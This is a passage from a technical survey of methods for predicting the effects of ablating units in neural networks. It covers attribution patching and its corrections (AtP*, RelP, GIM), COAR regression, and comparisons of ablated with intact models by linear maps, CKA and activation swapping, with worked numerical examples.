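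That explanation doesn't work for the last MLP. No unit comes after it, so only the final rescaling can respond to the patch. Its patching effect should therefore be close to the difference between its contributions on the two replies, but that effect was reportedly near zero, while its attribution was 5.60. Perhaps the 5.60 is its contribution on one reply and it contributes about as much on the other. Or, since the replies may differ in length, the patch may have missed the final token, where the model reads the reward.

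The early effects are also suspiciously large. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31, while the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected replies on helpfulness was 6.4. This suggests that the patch gave later layers misleading input, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The experiment is a good reason not to substitute direct attribution for intervention, but it is weak evidence about how well the two usually agree.

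### How stable the target is

The ablation results used to judge the predictions can also be wrong. Huang found an easily made error in an existing program for ablating attention heads. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768, and a matrix called the output projection mixes this list before the result is added to the residual stream. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the projection deletes that head, but zeroing 64 numbers after it deletes part of the combined output of all the heads.

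The correct and incorrect versions gave nearly unrelated results across the 144 heads (correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. A perfect predictor of the true effects would therefore have shown almost no correlation with the results of the incorrect version. Xu zeroes heads before the projection, so this error does not affect the clustering results.

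With the correct method, single-head ablation was very repeatable. Huang measured the effects on two separate halves of the copying prompts, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.974. If two measurements of the same effects have independent errors and a correlation of $r$, no predictor can be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{r}$ with either one. Here the limit is about 0.99, although the rule is only approximate for rank correlations. If feature ablations are anywhere near as repeatable, measurement noise cannot explain why the probes did so badly.

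The limit is lower when the predictor and the test use different kinds of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared zero with mean ablation in five models of up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks. It used gradient-based methods to find a circuit (a small set of important units) for each task, then measured how much ablating each circuit reduced accuracy on each task. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to choose the circuits. A perfect predictor of zero ablation would therefore have a correlation of only 0.80 with the effects of mean ablation on the second kind of neuron circuit.

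These correlations are for whole groups of units. Removing a group can have no effect on a model's accuracy or reduce it to almost nothing, and such large differences are easy to reproduce. Individual units are harder to rank consistently, as Li and Janson showed by comparing ablation methods, so a score that perfectly matched one method's ranking could still be a mediocre predictor of another's.

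## Predictions that also use gradients or a sample of ablations

In Guo and colleagues' tests with sparse autoencoders, a gradient predicted the sign of a feature's ablation effect over 90% of the time, while probes fitted to activations mostly failed. The gradient has an advantage because it depends on the weights between the unit and the output, which recorded activations don't include. It gives a first-order estimate of the effect, which researchers call attribution patching when the replacement value comes from another prompt.

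It comes from a Taylor expansion. Let $Y(z)$ be the output as a function of one unit's activation, with later units free to respond. Replacing $z$ with $z'$ changes the output by

$$Y(z') - Y(z) = (z'-z)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial z} + \tfrac12\,(z'-z)^\top \frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial z^2}\,(z'-z) + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. Unlike direct logit attribution, it estimates the total effect, because the gradient passes through all the later units.

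The method is attractive because it needs only two runs and one backward pass to cover every unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them one at a time would take as many runs.

### When the straight line works

Suppose an attention head can attend to only two tokens, "Mary" and "John". It computes an attention score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weight on "Mary" is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose also that the head adds $4\sigma(a)$ to the logit difference.

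| Change in $a$ | Weight on "Mary" | Gradient at the start | First-order estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0 | 0.62 to 0.50 | 0.940 | −0.470 | −0.490 |
| 8 to 0 | 0.9997 to 0.50 | 0.0013 | −0.011 | −1.999 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.50 to 0.9997 | 1.000 | +8.000 | +1.999 |

In the first row, the estimate is within 4% of the truth. In the second, the softmax is saturated, with nearly all the weight already on "Mary", so the gradient with respect to $a$ is close to zero. The estimate is about 190 times too small. In the third, $a$ starts where the curve is steepest and ends where it is flat, so the estimate is four times too large.

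Overestimates like the one in the third row also occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for the connections between units and found a weak fit ($R^2 = 0.27$). The slope of the best-fitting line was 0.531, so a typical estimate was about twice the real effect. For one extreme connection, moving its activation gradually towards the replacement value traced a curve that flattened out, as $\sigma$ does between 0 and 8.

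### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope all the way from $z$ to $z'$ instead of only at the start:

$$Y(z') - Y(z) = (z'-z)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial z}\Big|_{z+t(z'-z)}\,dt$$

In the saturated example, four points on the path are enough for a close estimate. The gradients at $a = 7, 5, 3$ and $1$ are 0.004, 0.027, 0.181 and 0.786, which average 0.249. Multiplying this average by the change in $a$ of −8 gives an estimated effect of −1.995, compared with a true effect of −1.999.

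For a single unit this is unnecessary, because running the network once at $z'$ gives the exact answer. Practical versions therefore change all the units at once, for example by gradually moving the token vectors of one prompt towards those of the other, and collect every unit's gradient at a few points along the path, so a few runs cover the whole network. But the other units have also changed at these points, so a unit's score may not match the effect of ablating that unit alone.

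### AtP\* and its two repairs

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, keeps the single gradient and corrects the estimate where it tends to fail. They mainly worry about false negatives, which are important units with tiny estimates. False positives matter less to them because they then run real patches on the top-ranked units, which show whether each one matters.

Saturated attention is one cause of false negatives. A head computes each attention score from two vectors, a query at the position that is attending and a key at the position it may attend to. Patching a query or key sends the change straight into the softmax, where the gradient may be near zero. AtP\* therefore recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

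$$\text{estimate} = (\text{new weights} - \text{old weights})\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\,\text{weights}}$$

In the second row of the table, the weight on "Mary" falls by 0.4997 and the output's gradient with respect to that weight is 4, so the repaired estimate is −1.999. This estimate is exact because everything after the softmax is linear here, which isn't true in a real transformer. Repairing the estimates for all the model's queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

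The other cause is cancellation between paths. Suppose ablating a unit directly lowers the output by 2.0, but later units respond and raise it by 1.8, for a total effect of −0.2. If nonlinearities make the gradient overstate the response by 11%, the estimate is $-2.0 + 1.998 = -0.002$, a hundred times too small. A modest error on one path can have this effect whenever self-repair offsets most of a unit's direct effect.

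The remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient from flowing through one layer's output at a time and computes an estimate for every unit each time. It then adds up the absolute values of each unit's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole response comes from one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.002. The sum is 2.02, and dividing by 11 gives 0.18. This is close to the true 0.2 only by luck, since a model with 48 layers would give 0.04, but either value is far above 0.002 and would move the unit up the ranking. GradDrop loses the sign of the effect and needs one backward pass per layer.

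Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the worst false negatives among the neurons of Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in. For two of the three neurons they highlighted, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that false negative, it must have been between two indirect paths.

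They tested Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, and the corrections improved it further. Recomputing the softmax made the larger difference for attention. GradDrop helped mostly on single pairs of prompts, because cancellations vary from prompt to prompt and averaging hides them. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on matched prompts.

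This is good evidence that gradients can find important heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues note that they evaluated only the ranking, so their results don't show whether the predicted effect sizes are accurate. They also expect gradients to do worse on coarse units such as whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

### Coarse units and modified gradients

The results for MLP layers support that expectation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with real patches on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swapped places. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, while the paper's own method reached 0.956 with the same amount of compute. That method also did better in the other seven models tested (the two smaller versions of GPT-2 and five models from three other families), with the largest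 gains on MLP outputs and the residual stream. A researcher could not have trusted the plain gradient for the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, though some of its estimates may have been good, because a few very wrong ones can bring this kind of correlation close to zero.

RelP replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. A backward pass computes these coefficients while treating some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the scaling factor in LayerNorm, and part of each neuron's nonlinear function.

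The last of these shows why a modified gradient can be more accurate than the true one. GELU, a common nonlinear function, multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x = -1$ its output is −0.159, so setting $x$ to 0 changes the output by +0.159. The gradient at −1 is −0.083, so the first-order estimate of this change is −0.083, which has the wrong sign. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ at its intact value of 0.159, which gives an estimate of +0.159. This is equivalent to using the slope of the straight line from the current point to the origin instead of the slope of the curve at the current point. The estimate is exact for zero ablation of the neuron's input and approximate for other replacement values.

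### Softmax redistribution

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the gradient is small even though a group of attention scores matters a great deal. A head attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher suppresses one of the first two scores, the softmax moves that token's weight to the other, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output drops to 0 only if the researcher suppresses both scores, which moves the weight to the third token.

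The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $s_k$ be the weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ the output's sensitivity to that weight. The output's sensitivity to score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

Each term in the sum is small if token $k$ gets little weight or if it is as useful as token $j$. When all the tokens with substantial weight are equally useful, every term is small, and so is the gradient.

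Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, dividing all the scores by a number above 1 (2 in the paper). This spreads the weight more evenly, so tokens that are less useful also enter the sum. Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0, the three values are the same as before, and ablation sets a score to 0.

| | Change in the head's output |
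|---|---|
| Ablating one of the two high scores | −0.009 |
| Sum of the two single ablations | −0.017 |
| Ablating both | −0.324 |
| Estimate for both, ordinary gradient | −0.036 |
| Estimate for both, temperature 2 | −0.119 |

The higher temperature brings the estimate closer to the joint effect, but it still captures only about a third of it. For a single ablation, the ordinary gradient gives −0.018, and raising the temperature would make the estimate less accurate, because ablating one score has almost no effect. GIM therefore estimates a different quantity from attribution patching. Edin and colleagues accept this, and write that the right choice depends on whether the intervention would change several scores or only one.

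GIM also treats the scaling factor in LayerNorm as a constant, as RelP does, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. For example, if $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$ with $X = 3$, their product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient of the product with respect to $X$ is 120, so the estimated drop is $120 \times 3 = 360$, twice the true value. Halving is only a rough correction in a transformer, because a head may affect one factor much more than the other.

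Edin and colleagues evaluated GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Each method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones as a circuit and ablates the rest. A score called CPR measures how well the model still performs, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The tests covered IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four models of up to 8 billion parameters.

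| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients, path through the inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

A CPR above 1 means the circuits outperformed the full model, which can happen when the discarded connections opposed the right answer. A second score, CMD, measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. On CMD, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients.

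Neither score measures how well a method predicts a single ablation. The benchmark includes a method that actually patches every connection separately, so its ranking of single effects is correct by construction. Yet on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, this method had a CPR of 0.85, compared with 2.47 for GIM. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was slightly ahead, with 2.30 against 2.24. A good circuit needs units that work together once everything else is removed, and effects measured in the intact model can be a poor guide to which units do.

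It is also uncertain how much softmax redistribution contributes to these results. Edin and colleagues found cases of it among the most important 1% of attention weights in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. But when they removed GIM's three changes one at a time in a related test of which input words matter, the temperature change usually made the least difference. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2 2B, a score for how much the chosen words mattered fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature change, to 0.37 without the LayerNorm change and to 0.09 without the halving.

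### The gradient-causal gap

Some researchers use gradients more crudely, assuming that a unit is important if its weights have large gradients. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026), a small single-author study, tested this assumption on four-layer transformers with four attention heads and one MLP per layer, or 20 units in total. Each model learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, with ten random seeds for each task. Ye then tested the models on longer lists, choosing for each model a length at which it was right 20% to 75% of the time.

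For each unit, Ye compared the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the unit's weights with the drop in accuracy under mean ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.11 to 0.73 across seeds.

Ye names two kinds of error. "Hidden Heroes" are units that rank at least six places higher by ablation than by gradient, and "Gradient Bloats" are units with the opposite mismatch. Across the ten seeds, 7 of 200 units were Heroes in reversal and 33 of 200 in sorting, while 17 were Bloats in reversal and 36 in sorting.

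In the sorting model with the lowest correlation, the seed most favourable to the argument, ablating the top two Heroes lowered accuracy on longer lists from 65% to 33%, while ablating the top two Bloats instead raised it to 68.5%. In a reversal model, ablating two Bloats lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 8.5%, so a unit ranked as a Bloat can still matter. Ye also ablated Bloats in nine sorting models and tested the models on lists of familiar length. Accuracy improved in five, but in one it fell from 91% to 52%.

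The study gives reason to doubt gradient size as a measure of importance, but it doesn't test attribution patching. Ye's score measures how sensitive the loss is to a unit's weights. Unlike attribution patching, it has no sign and doesn't include the change that ablation makes to the unit's activation. The score is also suspect because the gradient with respect to every weight is zero at a minimum of the training error, however important the weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon starts from this fact. The two tasks also differ in more than complexity, and two tasks are too few to show that the correlation generally falls as tasks get harder.

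### Learning from random ablations

If researchers can afford some real ablations, they can fit a model to the results and use it to predict others. This is level 3 of the ladder. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a given input, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the units, for example 5% of them, ablate all of them at once and record the output.
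2. Repeat this many thousands of times with different subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which units were present. If $C$ is the set of ablated units, the model is

$$f(C) \approx b + \sum_{i\notin C} w_i$$

4. To predict the result of ablating a new subset, add up the coefficients $w_i$ of the units that remain.

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. The units were convolutional filters in the first two classifiers and rows of weight matrices in the third, a vision transformer. Ablating a unit meant setting its weights to zero. The output was the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any other class. They compared COAR with adding up first-order estimates and with adding up the true effects of ablating each unit alone. The last three columns give the average correlation between predicted and measured outputs on subsets not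 used in the fitting.

| Network | Units | Subsets used for fitting | Share ablated | Gradient | Single ablations | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 | 200,000 | 5% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Two other baselines adapted from integrated gradients had correlations of 0.11 or less. Shah and colleagues report that COAR also made good predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

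The comparison with gradients needs care because Shah and colleagues' gradient baseline, which they note resembles attribution patching, works on weights instead of activations. COAR also used far more information, with about 22 ablated runs for every unit in ResNet-18, while the gradient baseline had none. COAR still beat the baselines with a half to a fifth as many samples, but even that is a large number of runs per input.

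The gradient baseline approximates single ablations, which are themselves poor predictors here, so even a perfect approximation would have scored only 0.34 on ResNet-50. Gradients can be the better choice for finding single units with large effects. When Kramár and colleagues tried a similar estimate from random subsets on Pythia, attribution patching, a gradient method, found the important units with less compute.

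### Additive on average

Why does COAR predict subsets better than the true single effects do? The interaction terms from the theoretical results give the answer. Suppose a researcher ablates each unit independently with probability $\alpha$. With enough data, the regression coefficient of unit $i$ is the average effect of removing it while a random selection of other units is missing. By Proposition 2 of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, this is

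$$w_i = d_i + \sum_{R\neq\emptyset}\alpha^{|R|}\,I_{R\cup\{i\}}$$

where $R$ runs over all sets of other units, $d_i$ is the effect of ablating $i$ alone, and $I$ is the interaction. COAR fixes the size of the subset instead, which makes little difference when there are thousands of units. A coefficient thus includes a fraction $\alpha$ of each pair interaction, $\alpha^2$ of each three-way interaction, and so on.

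Tiny interactions between units can add up when many units are ablated together. Ablating 5% of the units in ResNet-50 removes 1,136 of them. If a unit has an effect of 0.01 when ablated alone and an average interaction of −0.000005 with each other unit, its average effect in those ablations is only about 0.004. A sum of single-unit effects leaves out these interactions, while the regression coefficients include their average effect.

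COAR's success therefore shows that the effects of random ablations are roughly additive around a typical damaged network. But a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.42, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The predictions also get worse as the test subsets grow. When Shah and colleagues fitted COAR on 5% ablations of ResNet-50 and tested it on 10%, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48. A fully additive network would show no decline, although Shah and colleagues describe this kind of decline as graceful.

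An additive model can fit almost perfectly even when a few units interact strongly. Suppose a network has 1,000 units that each add 0.1 to the output, plus two backup units that together add 1 as long as either is present. A researcher ablates each unit with probability 5%. Both backups are missing in only one subset in 400, so the regression gives each of them a coefficient of 0.05. The additive model then explains 99.5% of the variance across random subsets, but it predicts that ablating exactly those two units causes a loss of 0.1, when the real loss is 1.

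Random sampling almost never ablates a larger group of heads and all their backups together. The three name movers of GPT-2 small have eight known backups, and ablating each unit independently with probability 5% would remove all eleven heads about five times in $10^{15}$ attempts. A high held-out correlation on random subsets is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of ablating such a group.

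Shah and colleagues also used COAR to choose which units to delete, which tests the coefficients on subsets that are not random. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of faces, ablating 26 of the 22,720 units raised accuracy from 47% to 85% on the group of people the network had classified least accurately, and lowered overall accuracy by 5%. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating three units corrected the label of a single image from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". So the coefficients can be useful well outside the sampled subsets. But this procedure selects units whose individual coefficients are large, so it would miss a pair of backups with coefficients of 0.05 each.

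## Aligning the ablated model with the original

COAR uses only the final output of each ablated run. The same run also produces activations in every layer after the deletion, and comparing them with the intact model's can show how the damage spreads and which units respond to it. Researchers run both models on the same inputs and record the same activations from a later layer. This gives two tables, $H$ for the intact model and $H'$ for the ablated one, with a row for each input and a column for each activation.

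Because the two models have the same weights, matching columns describe the same unit, and the simplest comparison is to subtract one table from the other. In the ReLU network whose backup unit stayed at 0 in the intact recording, zeroing $p$ raises the backup $b$ from 0 to $x$ and leaves the inert unit $n$ at 0, so a few ablated runs are enough to tell them apart. In a transformer, the dot product of the change in each unit's write with the unembedding direction for the answer gives the change in that unit's direct contribution. These changes add up to the total effect as long as the final rescaling stays fixed.

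### Fitting a map between the two models

Subtraction gives a separate number for every unit and input. A linear map is a more compact description. Researchers can fit $H' \approx HA + c$ on some inputs and test it on others, which shows how well the intact activations predict the ablated ones. They can also fit the map in the other direction, from $H'$ to $H$, to see how much of the original information is still linearly recoverable. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe the usual score, which for the second direction is

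$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|H - H'B\|_F^2}{\|H\|_F^2}$$

where every column has a mean of 0 and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

How well the map fits depends on its direction. Suppose $H$ has two independent columns of equal variance and the ablation sets the second to zero. The map from $H$ to $H'$ fits perfectly by multiplying the second column by zero. The map from $H'$ to $H$ has an $R^2$ of only 0.5, because $H'$ contains no information about the lost column. A perfect fit from $H$ to $H'$ is therefore compatible with any amount of damage.

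A map that fits held-out inputs well may also fail on inputs of a different kind. In the ReLU network, a map that copies $p$ into $b$ fits every input between 0 and 1. At $x = -0.5$ it predicts that $b$ will be −0.5 in the ablated model, but the real value is 0, and a ReLU unit can't be negative. Small samples cause a similar problem. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) fitted rotations between layers of 512 activations and notes that 100 or 500 examples leave the rotation undetermined in the directions that the examples don't span. Guo and colleagues' probes had the same problem with eleven prompts.

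Researchers can fit the map from $H'$ to $H$ without running the ablated model when the ablation deletes a block of consecutive layers. The next layer then receives the residual stream from before the block, which the intact model has already computed. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) used this in *Ghosted Layers* to repair models after such deletions. They recorded the stream before and after the block on 32 passages of web text, fitted a matrix to map the first to the second, and inserted the matrix where the block had been. The table gives LLaMA-3.1-8B's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks, where guessing would score about 36%.

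| | 7 of 32 layers deleted | 11 of 32 layers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Deletion only | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Deletion plus fitted matrix | 60.0% | 53.9% |

The matrix transferred from web text to benchmark questions, so it generalises to new inputs. But it estimates how much of the damage a correction could undo, rather than the damage itself. With seven layers deleted, the model did little better than guessing, and adding the matrix recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. Optimal Brain Surgeon raised the same distinction between deleting a unit and deleting it with a refit. Yun and colleagues fit a separate matrix for each deleted block, so their results don't show that a matrix for one block would work for another.

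A fitted correction can make a model with deleted layers perform worse than no correction. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) compared two corrections for such a model, one that predicts the later state directly and one that predicts only the change from the earlier state. The model scored 45.78 with no correction, 36.96 with direct prediction and 46.85 with the predicted change. Both corrections used the same data and can express the same linear maps with a constant term, so ordinary least squares with ample data would give the same map either way. The gap between their scores presumably comes from directions that the data barely determined, where direct prediction defaults to erasing the signal and predicting the change defaults to leaving it alone.

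### Centred kernel alignment and the rotation problem

Similarity indices reduce the comparison to a single number. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\|H'^\top H\|_F^2}{\|H^\top H\|_F\;\|H'^\top H'\|_F}$$

again with centred columns. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained from different random weights, where the seventh neuron of one has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of the other. They therefore chose an index that stays the same if someone rotates either set of activations or multiplies all of them by a constant.

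That property is a drawback for ablation, because the later weights are fixed and each applies to a specific activation. Suppose two activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and an ablation turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(-h_2, h_1)$, a rotation by 90 degrees. Computed from covariances, the numerator of CKA is $0^2 + (-1)^2 + 1^2 + 0^2 = 2$ and the denominator is $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2 = 2$, so CKA is 1. But a later unit that takes the first activation as input now receives $-h_2$ instead of $h_1$.

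| Comparison of $H$ and $H'$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 |
| $R^2$ of the best linear map, in either direction | 1 |
| Correlation between the old and new first activation | 0 |
| Average squared error for a unit that reads the first activation | 2 |

The error is twice what it would be if the first activation were 0. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent and normally distributed, the rotation doesn't change their joint distribution, so a check for unusual activations wouldn't detect the problem either.

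An exact rotation is an unlikely result of deleting a head. A more realistic problem is that CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. If an ablation removes some principal components (the uncorrelated directions that account for the variance of the activations) and leaves the rest alone, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

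where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. With two components of variance 10 and 1, removing the smaller leaves CKA at 0.995 and removing the larger lowers it to 0.10. If the later layers read only the smaller one, CKA is nearly perfect when the output has lost its entire signal, and close to zero when the output hasn't changed.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, demonstrated the first kind of error in BERT. They deleted principal components from the last layer, smallest first, until each index exceeded its typical value for two networks trained from different random weights. CKA reached that point after 97% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after the best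 rotation, reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier and found a threshold of 99% for CKA. By contrast, when *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the largest component from artificial data, CKA fell to 0.27.

Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures the average agreement, over many possible tasks, between the best linear readouts from the two sets of activations. These readouts are fitted separately to each set, whereas an ablated model has to use the readouts it had before the ablation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that such indices were not designed to show that two networks have the same mechanism.

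CKA is more suitable when the ablated network will be retrained. *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective* (2024) removes each layer separately, compares the ablated network with the original by CKA, uses the scores to choose which layer to delete, and retrains the rest. Without retraining, CKA can understate the damage. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) removed individual weights from image classifiers and found that CKA often stayed above 0.8 with 40% of the weights gone, while accuracy fell much more steeply, especially in vision transformers.

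### When an alignment counts as a prediction

All these comparisons require running the ablated model, except in the special case of deleted blocks. They belong on level 4 of the ladder, and a good fit describes an effect that the researcher has already measured. An alignment map predicts something only if it also works for inputs, units or networks that were not used to fit it.

Transfer to new inputs is the least useful of these. Predicting $H'$ on a new prompt requires running the intact model, and running the ablated model takes no more compute and gives the exact answer. Transfer to new units would be much more valuable, because a researcher could ablate a few heads and predict the effects of ablating the rest. But a map fitted to the deletion of one head describes only that deletion. To apply to other heads, it would need information about the deleted head as an input.

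A brief search found no published test of whether an alignment map transfers to units left out of the fit. The nearest result is in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), which fitted a predictor to the measured effects of deletions in an artificial network and tested it on unseen deletions. As the number of measured pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and the rank correlation rose from 0.629 to 0.883. The predictor recovered the redundancy built into the network but did not reliably recover the synergy. Like COAR, it learns from outcomes instead of aligned activations, and it was also given the results of single deletions.

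Some evidence of transfer between networks comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using a linear map to transfer these directions from a small model to a large one. *VERS* (2026) mapped a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used it to shorten the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. The maps preserved much less of the full activations. After a round trip through the small model's tools, the reconstructions accounted for 33% to 39% of the variance in two larger models, compared with 63% in the small model itself. A direction can therefore transfer well even when most of the activation does not, but neither result shows what happens when a unit is missing.

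A direct test is feasible in GPT-2 small:

1. In each layer, choose nine of the twelve heads for fitting and hold out three, making sure that the name movers are among those held out.
2. Ablate each fitting head on a set of prompts. Record the change $\delta$ in what the head writes and the resulting change $\Delta H$ in the residual stream several layers later.
3. Fit one shared map, $\Delta H \approx \delta B$, for all the fitting heads in the layer. Unlike a map for a single head, it can be applied to any head whose intact output and replacement value are known.
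4. Predict $\Delta H$ for the held-out heads on new prompts, then ablate them and compare.

The predictions would have to beat two simple baselines. One assumes that later units don't respond, so that $\Delta H = \delta$, and the other estimates the response from gradients. Researchers should also report results for the name movers separately, because most heads have little effect on later units, and a map could do well on average while missing the few cases where backups respond. To test transfer between networks, they would fit $B$ in one copy of the model and apply it to another copy trained from different random weights, after aligning the two intact copies.

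### Swapping activations and checking behaviour

Instead of measuring similarity, one can put one network's activations into another and check whether the second network still behaves as it should. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) does this with small networks that learned to count. Each network reads some object tokens and a trigger token, then must produce one response token per object. If a network that has counted five objects receives the relevant activations from another network that has counted three, it should produce three responses.

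The method learns a rotation $Q$ for each network, with an overall scale, that gathers the relevant information into the first few coordinates. To move information from network $j$ into network $i$, it computes

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big]$$

where $D$ keeps the first few coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the rotations until the swaps produce the right behaviour, while the networks' own weights stay fixed. The score is the share of new swaps that produce the right behaviour, in whichever direction does worse.

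Grant compared recurrent networks, which carry a running count in their hidden state, with two-layer transformers, which recompute the count from the tokens at every step. The hidden states of the two kinds of network were fairly similar according to CKA and a related index, representational similarity analysis (RSA), but swapping hidden states between the networks mostly failed. Replacing a transformer's hidden state doesn't change what it recomputes at the next step. CKA and RSA don't measure this difference because they compare activations without testing how each network uses them.

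RSA also made the opposite error, giving low similarity scores to the input embeddings of recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights, even though swapping the embeddings between networks worked well. The scores were low partly because RSA used rank correlation. Ordinary correlation brought them close to the maximum.

Grant's results also show why a learned map needs restrictions. In the older method of model stitching, a learned map transforms the first network's state, and the result replaces the second network's whole state. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, whereas Grant's method needed about four dimensions. A stitching map can use information that the first network contains but does not use, and it needs to produce only one adequate state for each behaviour. Restricted methods can also mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested distributed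 alignment search, the single-network method that Grant built on. Swaps along learned directions often had larger effects than swapping the whole state at the same place, and some changed the output where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

Grant compares separately trained or fine-tuned networks, not an ablated model with its original. For an ablated model, a learned rotation could hide the damage. In the 90-degree example, training would find the rotation that undoes the change, and the swaps would succeed. Copying activations without a map avoids this problem, and is possible because the two models share the same coordinates. Copying the complete state of a later layer at every token position would only reproduce the ablated model's output, but copying the activations of one unit at a time could show which changes cause the damage and which offset it.

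### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Ablation and swapping can both produce activations that the intact model never would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this divergence and show that it is hard to avoid. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Copying the first activation from the point $(r, 0)$ into the state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the origin. They prove that some swap will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Resample ablation of a neuron also copies one activation from another input, so the result applies there too.

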